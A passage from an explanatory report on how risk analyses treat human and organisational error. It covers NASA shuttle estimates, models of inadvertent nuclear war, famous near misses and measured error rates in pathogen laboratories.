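                  └─────── AND ────────┘
                            │
                            ▼
              Work resumes without a test
```

| | Post filled | Post vacant |
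|---|---|---|
| Technician skips the test | 5% | 30% |
| Supervisor doesn't ask for the result | 5% | 40% |
| Both | 0.25% | 12% |

The chance that work resumes without a test is (0.8 × 0.0025) + (0.2 × 0.12) = 0.026, or about one repair in 38. An inspector can also use the network to infer likely causes from an outcome. If she learns only that work resumed without a test, the probability that the post was vacant rises from 20 per cent to 0.024/0.026, or 92 per cent. She should therefore ask about staffing before she sends the technician for training.

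The director can use the same network to compare remedies. Training that halved the technician's rate of skipped tests would halve the risk, to 1.3 per cent. Keeping the post filled at all times would reduce it to 0.25 per cent. A lock that kept the door shut until somebody had tested the airflow would reduce it to 0.026 per cent, if the lock failed one time in a hundred.

A Bayesian network can't contain loops, but organisations have many. After a few quiet years, the director may leave the post vacant for longer, which makes an accident more likely, and after an accident she would fill it again. Zahra Mohaghegh and colleagues developed Socio-Technical Risk Analysis, or SoTeRiA, partly to handle such changes. It combines the usual risk assessment tools with models of how an organisation behaves over time. It also draws on social science to decide which arrows belong in the diagram, because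 without theory and evidence there is little basis for choosing one organisational model over another. Dutch researchers have linked management, behaviour and technology in a similar way, using full probability distributions so that maintenance can be slightly worse than usual instead of only good or bad.

None of this supplies the figures of 30 and 40 per cent in the second column. To measure them, somebody would have to record skipped tests in many laboratories, with and without a safety officer.

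### Can a survey measure safety culture?

Surveying the staff is much cheaper. Researchers usually use a questionnaire to measure safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger, mistakes and bad news. If the scores predicted accidents well, an analyst could enter one at the top of the network.

Self-reported data make it hard to establish whether an organisation's culture affects its accident rate. When the same people rate the culture and report their own accidents, a worker who is fed up with his employer may answer both sets of questions negatively, which creates a correlation even if the culture had no effect. An accident can also lower a worker's later rating of the culture, so a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

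Concealment can even reverse the result. Suppose that staff in an open laboratory tear 20 gloves a year and report 18 of them, while staff in a secretive one tear 40 and report 4. The reports would make the secretive laboratory look more than four times as safe, even though it had twice as many torn gloves.

An organisation's stated culture can be far from its real one. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis. NASA might therefore have received a perfect score on a questionnaire that asked employees whether they were allowed to stop an operation.

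A better test would survey staff first and then count later accidents using records that the respondents don't control. Even then, only common accidents, such as cuts and falls, would happen often enough to test the survey scores. A laboratory that keeps its floors dry may still be careless about airflow, so a score that predicted falls would be weak evidence of how likely a virus is to escape.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

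Analysts and the people who check their work also belong to the socio-technical system. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe is really the probability given that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A a sound argument and ¬A a flawed one. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, and that one argument in a thousand of this quality has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues also suppose that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure.

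The result depends heavily on P(X | ¬A), which is also the hardest part to estimate:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

Even in the last row, the overall chance is twice the reported figure. Anyone who accepts the figure of one in a billion must therefore believe that the catastrophe would be extraordinarily unlikely even if the report were wrong. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument. The same applies to a calculation that an American warhead meets the limit of one premature detonation in a billion.

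A flaw rate of one in a thousand isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or copying. Not all of these errors would change a paper's conclusion, but many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

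Their main example comes from particle physics. Before the American accelerator RHIC began running, physicists calculated the risk that it would produce a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the risk they calculated.

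The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The accelerator had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected calculation reduced the limit on the risk even further, to less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument therefore doesn't mean that the danger is real, and P(X | ¬A) can be very small.

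Some physicists have given much lower figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. With a number that small, the first term of the formula adds practically nothing, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the case in which the argument is wrong.

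One objection is that an error could just as easily have made the risk look too high. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but if the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher. Another objection is that no argument is certain, so the formula would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million brings the estimate to about one in ten million.

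A second safety argument also helps, but much less if both teams learned the theory from the same textbooks and could make the same mistake.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one.

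The groups also disagreed about individual parts. The main engines' manufacturer estimated a failure rate of one in 10,000. NASA's engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center estimated one in 300, and their managers estimated one in 100,000. NASA officials justified their confidence by writing that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

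The shuttle programme flew 135 missions and lost two orbiters, or about one in every 68 flights. At 95 per cent confidence, that record is compatible with a true rate between about one in 560 and one in 19. The engineers' estimate falls within this range, while the managers' is far outside it.

This comparison slightly favours the engineers, because Feynman wrote after *Challenger*, when they already knew of one loss in 25 flights. A fairer test uses only the 110 flights that followed, one of which ended in disaster. The chance of at least one loss in those flights would have been 67 per cent at the engineers' rate and 0.1 per cent at the managers'. NASA had also made the boosters safer by then, which makes the managers' figure seem even less plausible.

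Quantitative methods didn't protect NASA from this overconfidence. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that the agency commissioned risk analyses before *Challenger* but required the analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster failure at one in 100,000, so the analysts concluded that NASA would lose a shuttle once in several thousand flights. Later analysts had more freedom and produced better estimates. A study completed in 1995 put the chance of a loss between one in 76 and one in 230.

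Paté-Cornell and Dillon also reviewed the models that NASA was building around 2000. These models left out errors in work such as maintenance, and seemed to assume that astronauts never made mistakes, except perhaps during landing. They also left out the chance that a skilled crew would rescue a failing flight. Because some omissions lowered the estimated risk and others raised it, nobody could tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

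### Numbers for choosing remedies

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that these figures are falsely precise. The tile estimate changed by a factor of three when two tiles fell off, and the managers' estimate was wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

The usual reply is that the numbers are for deciding what to fix first. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to a 1988 review of NASA's methods after *Challenger*, describes the output of such work as a set of issues in order of priority. If Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had overestimated the risk of every tile by a factor of ten, the same tiles would still have ranked as the most critical. One reviewer rejected their study because it wasn't based on "data", by which he meant shuttles that NASA had already lost to tile failure. By that standard, nobody could have used the study to prevent the first such loss.

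This reply works only when the errors affect all the options about equally. In the invented laboratory, filling the vacant post reduced the risk much more than training did. Suppose a vacancy has a weaker effect, and the technician and the supervisor each fail 10 per cent of the time when the post is empty. The risk is then 0.4 per cent. Filling the post lowers it to 0.25 per cent and training lowers it to 0.2 per cent, so training is now better. The lock is by far the best remedy in both versions. The director can install it without knowing how much a vacancy affects the failure rates, but she would need better data to choose between the other two.

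A ranking also covers only what the analyst included. The map of critical tiles did not cover the carbon edge of *Columbia*'s wing. Early studies of other shuttle systems found that components outside NASA's most critical category could contribute as much as 30 per cent of the risk, so a list confined to that category would have missed them.

Some decisions require the absolute probability. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a NASA presentation, describes how managers first used risk estimates to compare upgrades, then later to help decide whether a shuttle was ready to fly and whether to send one to the Hubble Space Telescope. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable in such cases, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but the decision-maker should see the estimate's whole range and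 know which human failures it leaves out.

When a government is deciding whether to let a laboratory create a more transmissible virus, the laboratory might put the chance of a pandemic at one in a billion. Officials should then spend less time on that figure than on how the laboratory might be wrong and what would happen if it were.

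## How do models of accidental nuclear war treat human decisions?

A president who is told that missiles are on the way may have only minutes to decide how to respond, whereas officials can take months to question a laboratory's safety case. A few researchers have tried to estimate how often a false warning could start an unintended nuclear war.

Specialists use the term "inadvertent nuclear war" for a war that starts when one side mistakenly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counter-attack. In an accidental or unauthorised launch, by contrast, a weapon flies or explodes without an order from the country's leaders. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents one of the few quantitative models and estimates the yearly chance of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia.

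### From a sensor to the president

Both countries watch for missiles with satellites, which detect the hot exhaust of a launch, and with radars, which detect missiles in flight. In the American system, a warning passes through three conferences:

1. One type of sensor reports a possible attack. Operators hold a *Missile Display Conference* and investigate.
2. If a second type of sensor agrees, they call a *Threat Assessment Conference*.
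3. If commanders have high confidence in the warning, they call a *Missile Attack Conference* and brief the president and the secretary of defense, who decide whether to launch before the missiles arrive.

Public figures on these conferences cover 1977 to 1983.

| Conference | Number in seven years |
|---|---|
| Missile Display | 999 (between 43 and 255 a year) |
| Threat Assessment | 6 (two a year in three of the years) |
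| Missile Attack | None |

More than 99 per cent of the alarms therefore went no further than the first step. The military has released no figures since the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues assumed that the rates hadn't changed much. They also assumed that the Russian system works in roughly the same way. Here is a simplified version of their fault tree:

```
Leaders launch because of a false alarm
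└── OR
    ├── In calm: AND
    │   ├── Two types of sensor report an attack
    │   ├── Commanders take the alarm to the leaders
    │   └── The leaders order a launch
    └── In a crisis: AND
        ├── The two countries are in a crisis
        ├── OR
        │   ├── Two types of sensor report an attack
        │   └── One type does, and nobody explains it in time
        ├── Commanders take the alarm to the leaders
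        └── The leaders order a launch
```

The full tree also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country blames on the other, but this added little to the result.

A false alarm is more likely to pass the checks during a crisis. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, the American warning command gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about whether an attack was likely, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence already points to an attack, so a false signal from one faulty sensor is enough. Commanders also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, so in a crisis they would have treated an unexplained breakdown as a sign of attack. This dependence is particularly dangerous because the same crisis makes leaders more willing to launch and removes one of the checks on the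 warning.

Barrett and colleagues put the most likely chance of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 at 2 per cent a year, with a maximum of 6 per cent. They assumed that it would last 13 to 30 days, which averages about 14 hours of crisis a year. Those hours account for roughly half of the mean risk in the model, so an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

### Minutes to decide

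Decision time runs from the moment when the evidence is strong enough to act on until the last moment when leaders could order a coordinated counter-attack. The values are in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), along with an estimate that operators take about 3.5 minutes on average to identify a low-level false alarm. If the average is y minutes, the chance that an alarm remains unexplained after w minutes is

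P(unexplained) = e^(−w/y)

The table applies this formula to the most likely decision times in a crisis.

| Apparent attack | Minutes to decide | Alarms still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| On Russia, from American soil | 16 | 1% |
| On Russia, from a nearby submarine | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |
| On the US, from Russian soil | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| On the US, from a nearby submarine | 3.25 | 40% |

At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, a country would have about twelve low-level alarms during a 30-day crisis. If they all looked like missiles launched from American soil, Russian operators would have about a one-in-nine chance of failing to explain at least one in time. If they looked like missiles from a submarine just off the coast, the operators would run out of time on nearly all twelve.

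Both countries could therefore reduce the risk by keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. They could also take their forces off alert part of the time, at moments the other side couldn't detect. Barrett and colleagues ran their model 10,000 times with different combinations of inputs and compared these measures.

| Policy | Median yearly probability of inadvertent war |
|---|---|
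| No change | 0.009 |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.005 |
| Both move them away | 0.003 |
| Both lower their alert level half the time | 0.005 |

With no change in policy, the mean probability was 0.02, or about one war every 50 years. The mean was higher than the median because some combinations produced very high risks. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.0002 and 0.07, a 350-fold range.

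The historical record can't narrow this range much. Barrett and colleagues point out that 37 years without such a war rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 8 per cent. Even at 2 per cent a year, the chance of going 37 years without one would be 47 per cent.

### One rocket and a uniform prior

The fault tree includes two human decisions. Commanders decide whether to report an alarm to the leaders, and the leaders decide whether to launch. No leader has ever launched because of a false alarm, but that doesn't mean the probability of such a launch is zero.

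Barrett and colleagues dealt with this by starting from a uniform prior, which means treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before looking at the evidence. They then updated it. If n alarms have passed without the event, the distribution for its probability p becomes

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, with mean 1/(n + 2)

The record of commanders' decisions covers about 30 alarms, which gives a mean of 1/32, or about 0.03. If both countries had serious alarms at the American rate for 37 years, there would be about 63 cases, and the mean would be 0.015.

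There is almost no record of leaders deciding whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues found one case in a period of calm (n = 1) and none in a crisis (n = 0). In that case, in 1995, Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and Russian leaders considered a nuclear response but decided against it. The average probability that leaders will launch is therefore one in two in a crisis, which is just the prior, and one in three in calm periods, which is the prior updated on the 1995 case.

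The result depends heavily on the analyst's prior about whether leaders would launch. If she was already fairly sure that they would launch in only one false alarm out of 100, the Norwegian rocket would hardly change her mind, and the mean yearly probability of war would fall from 0.02 to about 0.0005. If she thought that leaders would always launch, it would be about 0.05. The assumption about leaders can therefore raise the result by a factor of two and a half at most, but can lower it almost without limit. Barrett and colleagues recognise that their uniform distributions probably make some probabilities too high. They add that the total could still be too low, because the model leaves out many ways a war could start.

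Barrett and colleagues were right to keep operators' decisions separate from leaders' decisions, although this left them with almost no data. An operator who doubts a strange radar signal is in a different position from a president whose generals have just told him, with high confidence, that missiles are coming. Counting every officer who ever dismissed a false alarm would increase n, and thirty such cases would lower the leaders' figure to 0.03, but that figure would be based mostly on operators' decisions.

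Under the formula, halving the number of false alarms over the whole period barely reduces the estimated rate at which alarms reach the leaders, because it also halves the evidence that commanders can be trusted with them. Suppose commanders received 60 serious alarms in 37 years and took none of them to the leaders. The estimated rate is then (60/37) × (1/62), or 0.026 a year. With 30 alarms, it is (30/37) × (1/32), or 0.025. Barrett and colleagues found the same effect when they varied the alarm rate in the full model. A country that built better sensors today would keep its old evidence about commanders, so it should expect a larger reduction than this example shows.

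Comparisons between policies depend less on the prior, because the leaders' probability multiplies the risk under every option, but they still depend on it somewhat. If leaders would never launch in calm, moving both countries' submarines cuts the median tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.0003, instead of threefold. In the model, the extra time from moving the submarines helps operators explain an alarm, but a president with twenty minutes is as likely to launch as one with two. Real leaders would probably use the time to ask questions, in which case moving the submarines would help more than the table suggests.

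On the four-level scale, the leaders' decision counts as "given one probability", with one value for calm and another for crisis. Barrett and colleagues say that the shortcomings of their approach may be most obvious here, and that they mostly left out the large literature on how leaders make nuclear decisions. To reach "explained", a model would need to include causes that somebody could change, such as what the briefing covers and whether anyone present is assigned to argue that the alarm is false.

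### Fourteen ways to start a nuclear war

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out fourteen routes to nuclear war in two branches, and a false alarm is only one of them.

In the first branch, a country knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons and decides to use its own. This could follow a war between nuclear powers, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, and each of these could escalate on purpose or by mistake, which makes six scenarios. In the second branch, a country wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun. Four scenarios in this branch start with a real explosion that wasn't an act of war, such as an accident with a bomb. The other four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a research rocket, a technical fault or human error.

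Human error has its own place in the diagram, and Baum and colleagues connect it to training and morale, which commanders can change. But human error here covers only people who set off alarms. The model accounts for the people who stop them only through a single conditional probability, the chance that a false belief leads to a launch.

Baum and colleagues also collected 60 historical incidents, including the only nuclear war, in 1945. They declined to calculate a probability because they would have had to guess how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the British think tank Chatham House, argued that many incidents came very close, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had come very close since 1945.

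One of the incidents shows how wide the disagreement can be. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. By another, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky down, but the submarine never came close to firing the torpedo.

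### Hellman's one per cent

The engineer Martin Hellman is more willing to put numbers on such events. In a chapter called *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (not the NASA appendix of the same name), he suggests a chance of about 25 per cent that the crew would have used the torpedo, since one of the two officers wanted to. Two officers are a very small sample, and if the second account is correct, the figure should be much lower.

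Hellman also looks for evidence in near misses, using Concorde as an example. The supersonic airliner had a perfect safety record until its only fatal crash, in 2000. But its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash began in the same way, so an analyst who had investigated the earlier failures might have foreseen it.

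His 2008 model traced a similar chain from a provocation to a major crisis, then to the use of one nuclear weapon, and finally to full-scale war. As Baum and colleagues describe it, he estimated 0.06 provocations a year and a one-in-three chance that each would become a major crisis. He had no record for the last two steps, so he gave each a probability range of 0.1 to 0.5. Multiplying the four numbers gives a yearly probability of full-scale war between 0.0002 and 0.005. The whole 25-fold range comes from the two steps in which leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

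Hellman now estimates that the yearly risk of a major nuclear war from all causes is on the order of 1 per cent, or between a third of a per cent and 3 per cent. At 1 per cent, a child born today would have a 57 per cent chance of experiencing such a war by the age of 85. He settled on 1 per cent because 10 per cent seems too high after 66 years without a nuclear war between nuclear powers, and a tenth of a per cent seems too low. At a tenth of a per cent, the world could expect to last about a thousand years under present policies. With one major crisis every 66 years, it would face about fifteen crises like the one over Cuba in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

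That last step depends on how dangerous each crisis is, and the people who managed the one in 1962 disagreed. President Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If Kennedy's lower figure applied to every crisis, at least one of fifteen would almost certainly lead to nuclear war. With Bundy's figure, the chance would be only 14 per cent, and 0.1 per cent a year would no longer look too low. Hellman replies that Kennedy's advisers didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes, or about the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba to repel an invasion. This is a good reason to think Bundy's figure was too low, but not enough to work out by how much.

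Crises also differ from burst tyres because the people involved learn from them. Toton and Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, say that the superpowers learned from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to avoid direct confrontation, which made the rest of the Cold War more stable. Hellman assumes a constant risk because nobody knows when the next dangerous period will come.

His estimate is close to the median of 0.009 from Barrett and colleagues, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they took their crisis rate largely from his earlier work. Their figure also covers only inadvertent war between two countries, so if both estimates were right, the other routes to nuclear war would add very little to the risk.

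### The people who said no

In the best-known incidents, people caused some of the danger and also removed most of it.

| Incident | What started it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| American bomber, 1962 | The crew made a navigational error and flew towards the Soviet Union | Ground controllers in Alaska spotted it on radar |
| Training tape, 1979 | A technician loaded a simulated attack into a live warning computer | Officers checked the sensors and found no missiles |
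| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight looked like missile launches | The duty officer reported a false alarm |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A research rocket looked like a submarine's missile | Russian leaders decided to wait |
| Minot flight, 2007 | Crews loaded nuclear missiles onto a bomber by mistake | Nobody noticed for 36 hours |

Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, explains that using two types of sensor protects against a fault in one satellite or radar, but not against a false signal that arises outside the sensors. The training tape produced one such signal. A faulty computer chip produced another in 1980, and bomber crews prepared for take-off.

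In 1983 the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had five American missiles on his screens, but he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more, and the radars had found nothing. The model of Barrett and colleagues counts the incident as one more serious alarm that did not escalate. Petrov's reasoning would be more useful than the count, because it shows which false alarms someone like him might believe. The 1979 tape simulated a massive attack, so its size would not have made him doubt it, and only the sensors could have shown that it was false.

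Rowan, in Ahn and colleagues, argues that studies of near misses have concentrated on errors and faults and paid less attention to the judgement of the people who held back, sometimes against the rules. A model that includes human error but leaves out this restraint will overestimate the risk. But analysts should be careful about how much credit they give to restraint. Baum and colleagues point out that survival is weak evidence of safety here too, as it was for the particle accelerator. If somebody had launched in 1983, there might be few historians left to record how often people held back.

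Doubting an alarm is valuable when the prescribed response is to launch missiles, but it is a weakness when the response is to send a guard to look at the fence. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through three alarmed fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. The site had combined a new alarm system with the old one to save money, and the combination had produced about ten times as many false alarms.

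### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan used incidents like these in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to compare Perrow's theory of normal accidents with the more hopeful theory of high-reliability organisations. The American nuclear arsenal seemed to fit the more hopeful theory, because the military had money, discipline and an apparently excellent safety record.

Sagan found a long list of problems behind that record, many from the Cuban crisis. The Air Force went ahead with a scheduled missile test in California at the height of the crisis. Radar operators wrongly reported a launch from Cuba. An American spy plane got lost and flew into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear missiles. Sagan observed that only the discipline of individual pilots then controlled whether anyone used those missiles. In Rowan's summary, Sagan concluded that the pessimistic theory fits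 better and that the system is full of potential latent failures. Sagan also argued that strict discipline and isolation can encourage excessive loyalty, secrecy and sometimes the concealment of safety problems.

Leveson and colleagues think that his cases could support either theory. For example, the lost bomber in the table carried at least three hydrogen bombs and flew about 1,300 miles on the wrong course, coming within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. A pessimist would see a small mistake that nearly had enormous consequences, while an optimist would see a backup that worked, since the controllers found the bomber and corrected its course. The Defense Department took the optimistic view of its own performance in the Cuban crisis, praising an "exemplary degree of professional competence and skill".

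Both sides are also judging incidents without knowing how often the same work went well. The bomber's mistake happened in August 1962, when the Air Force was flying about twelve such missions a day, or more than 4,000 a year. One known error in thousands of flights could be a sign of great skill. But when the crisis began in October, the Air Force increased the number to 66 a day. Crews then had more than five times as many chances to make the same mistake, at a time when Soviet commanders were most likely to take a stray bomber for an attack. Sagan's evidence for this kind of interaction is stronger than his evidence that accidents are inevitable.

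Toton and Scouras go further and argue that nuclear deterrence could fail as a whole even if no component failed. If so, a fault tree that lists failed components would miss some routes to war. The navigation did fail in their bomber example, so the example doesn't support this argument, but it does show that a small failure can have a very large effect. That is a good reason to model how the parts affect each other.

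### Warheads and their handlers

The official figures for warhead safety look far more reassuring than any estimate for nuclear war, but they cover a narrower risk. Rowan notes that the Walske limit for accidents, a one-in-a-million chance of premature detonation, applies only once an accident has happened. It doesn't include the chance that a plane carrying the warhead will crash.

The full chance of detonation in an accident is therefore

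P(accident) × P(detonation | accident)

and the criteria limit only the second term. If a warhead has more than one chance in 1,000 of being in an accident during its lifetime, accidents can contribute more risk than the one-in-a-billion limit for normal conditions allows. Careless handling could make accidents ten times as common, and the warhead would still meet both criteria.

An accident can also disable several safeguards at once. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them had four safety switches. The break-up disabled two and the crash broke a third, so only the fourth prevented a detonation.

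Rowan warned that these calculations may leave out errors in handling deployed weapons, and the Minot flight shows why that matters. Air Force crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Crews broke protocol throughout the operation, and the weapons sat unguarded on a runway overnight. If the plane had caught fire, the airmen wouldn't have known to start the emergency procedures for nuclear weapons. The warheads worked as designed, so a calculation based on component failures would have shown no problem.

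Other official studies may fill part of this gap. The Defense Department's analyses of inadvertent and unauthorised launches cover the missile and its controls as well as the warhead, and include human errors and malicious acts. Rowan found no public account of how officials use the results or what standard a weapon must meet. The departments and laboratories that assess the weapons also build, maintain and deploy them, although outside experts review some of the work.

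### What governments have asked for

In his 2008 paper, Hellman proposed that prestigious scientific bodies estimate how likely nuclear deterrence is to fail. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works on nuclear strategy, the proposal eventually led Congress to order a study. That study, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviewed the methods but did not estimate the risk.

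The National Academies committee identified seven kinds of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, including accidental, unauthorised and misinformed ones, and warned that they can overlap. It found little direct evidence about the probability of any of them, and said that expert opinion is often the only evidence available for some of the risks. It also concluded that comparing the risks of different options may help a decision-maker more than estimating the total risk. The submarine results fit this advice, since they are more robust than the figure of 2 per cent.

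A more recent incident shows how difficult it is to classify a cause. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a missile into Pakistan. The National Academies attribute the launch to a technical malfunction during maintenance, which was India's first explanation. But that August the Indian Air Force said officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them. In the scheme of Baum and colleagues, a false alarm from such a launch would count as a harmless event that looked like an attack, so the human error behind it wouldn't appear in the classification. The two countries fought for four days in May 2025, and it would have been much harder to convince Pakistan that a similar launch during those days was an accident.

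The second volume of *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) examines American government practice. The committee found many analyses of specific questions but few of the overall risk of nuclear war. Officials commonly rely on leaders' judgement, informed by intelligence about what adversaries might do. But the intelligence agencies don't analyse how those adversaries would react to American plans and choices, so an assessment based on their work could describe a Russian commander's nervousness in detail but omit the American exercise that caused it.

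## What do measurements show about human error in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens?

Until recently, almost nobody counted the mistakes that laboratory staff make in routine tasks such as transferring liquids and changing gloves. Staff do these tasks every day, so their mistakes should be much easier to measure than leaders' responses to false alarms of nuclear attack. Leaders have hardly ever faced such an alarm, so people who model nuclear war have to guess how they would respond.

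This became a practical problem in 2014, when the White House imposed a moratorium on some "gain-of-function" research, experiments that give a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) report in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that their firm found human error to be the dominant part of the risk. Most routes to an infection or a release begin with a human mistake, people fail more often than equipment, and a worker who panics or keeps quiet after an exposure can make the consequences much worse.

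Gryphon found only one set of human error measurements from biological laboratories, in a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians. Earlier risk assessments of laboratories had either left out human error or used a single rate for every kind of mistake. Gryphon therefore borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly nuclear power and aerospace. NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but so much data was missing that the firm could only compare the risks of different kinds of work.

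Gryphon estimated that a worker was about 32 times (1.5 orders of magnitude) more likely to respond wrongly to the airflow alarm after an exhaust fan failed than the fan was to fail. Both have to fail in this scenario, so halving either probability halves the risk, even though the worker's error is much more likely. But if a fan already fails very rarely, improving the alarm or the training is probably cheaper than making the fan even more reliable.

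### Counting spills with a glowing liquid

*Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations* (Kim, Wyneken and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of human reliability in biological laboratories. The researchers detected spills using GloGerm, a harmless product that glows under ultraviolet light.

Researchers slipped dummy samples into the normal workflow of clinical laboratories in Brazil, Jordan and Tunisia. Staff processed these like any patient's sample, and the researchers checked the surfaces for contamination at the end of the shift. At two American universities, volunteers who knew about the experiment used a pipette to fill plates with 96 small wells each, and the researchers inspected the work area after every plate.

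The median volunteer with significant laboratory experience made about 4 errors per 1,000 manipulations, compared with about 8 for the median volunteer with little experience. The volunteers had to say when they thought they had made an error, and they noticed at most 52 per cent of their errors.

If a worker fills the 96 wells one at a time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error per plate is 1 − (1 − p)^96, where p is the error rate per well. The lowest and highest rates in the table are the ends of the range that *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) gives for the same experiments. The last column assumes that the worker misses 48 per cent of errors.

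| Errors per 1,000 manipulations | Plates with at least one error | Plates with an unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% |
| 4 | 32% | 17% |
| 8 | 54% | 31% |
| 26 | 92% | 70% |

An experienced worker would therefore leave an unnoticed spill on about one plate in six. These figures are higher because they assume that errors are independent. If the same number of errors always came in pairs, because a worker who is tired or in a hurry makes several at once, the 32 per cent would fall to about 17 per cent. Dependence between errors lowers the risk here because one spill is enough to spoil a plate, whereas dependence between safety checks raises it.

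Kim and colleagues found comparable error rates in the two settings, and concluded that volunteers with harmless liquids can stand in for real laboratory staff. The similarity supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because volunteers may take more care when they are being watched and less care when nothing can hurt them, and these effects could cancel out. The clinical laboratories also weren't handling engineered influenza. Still, a rate of 4 in 1,000 (0.004) lies between the starting values for simple actions in SPAR-H (0.001) and HEART (0.02), so rates borrowed from other industries may be roughly right.

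Rates were higher for opening blood tubes by hand. In *Parameter Evaluation and Application Demonstration*, a study of a machine for this task, staff at five units opened 10,000 tubes manually, and the share that spilled ranged from 0.56 to 2.88 per cent across the units. A fivefold difference on the same simple task suggests that something about the units could be changed to reduce spills, although the figures don't show what.

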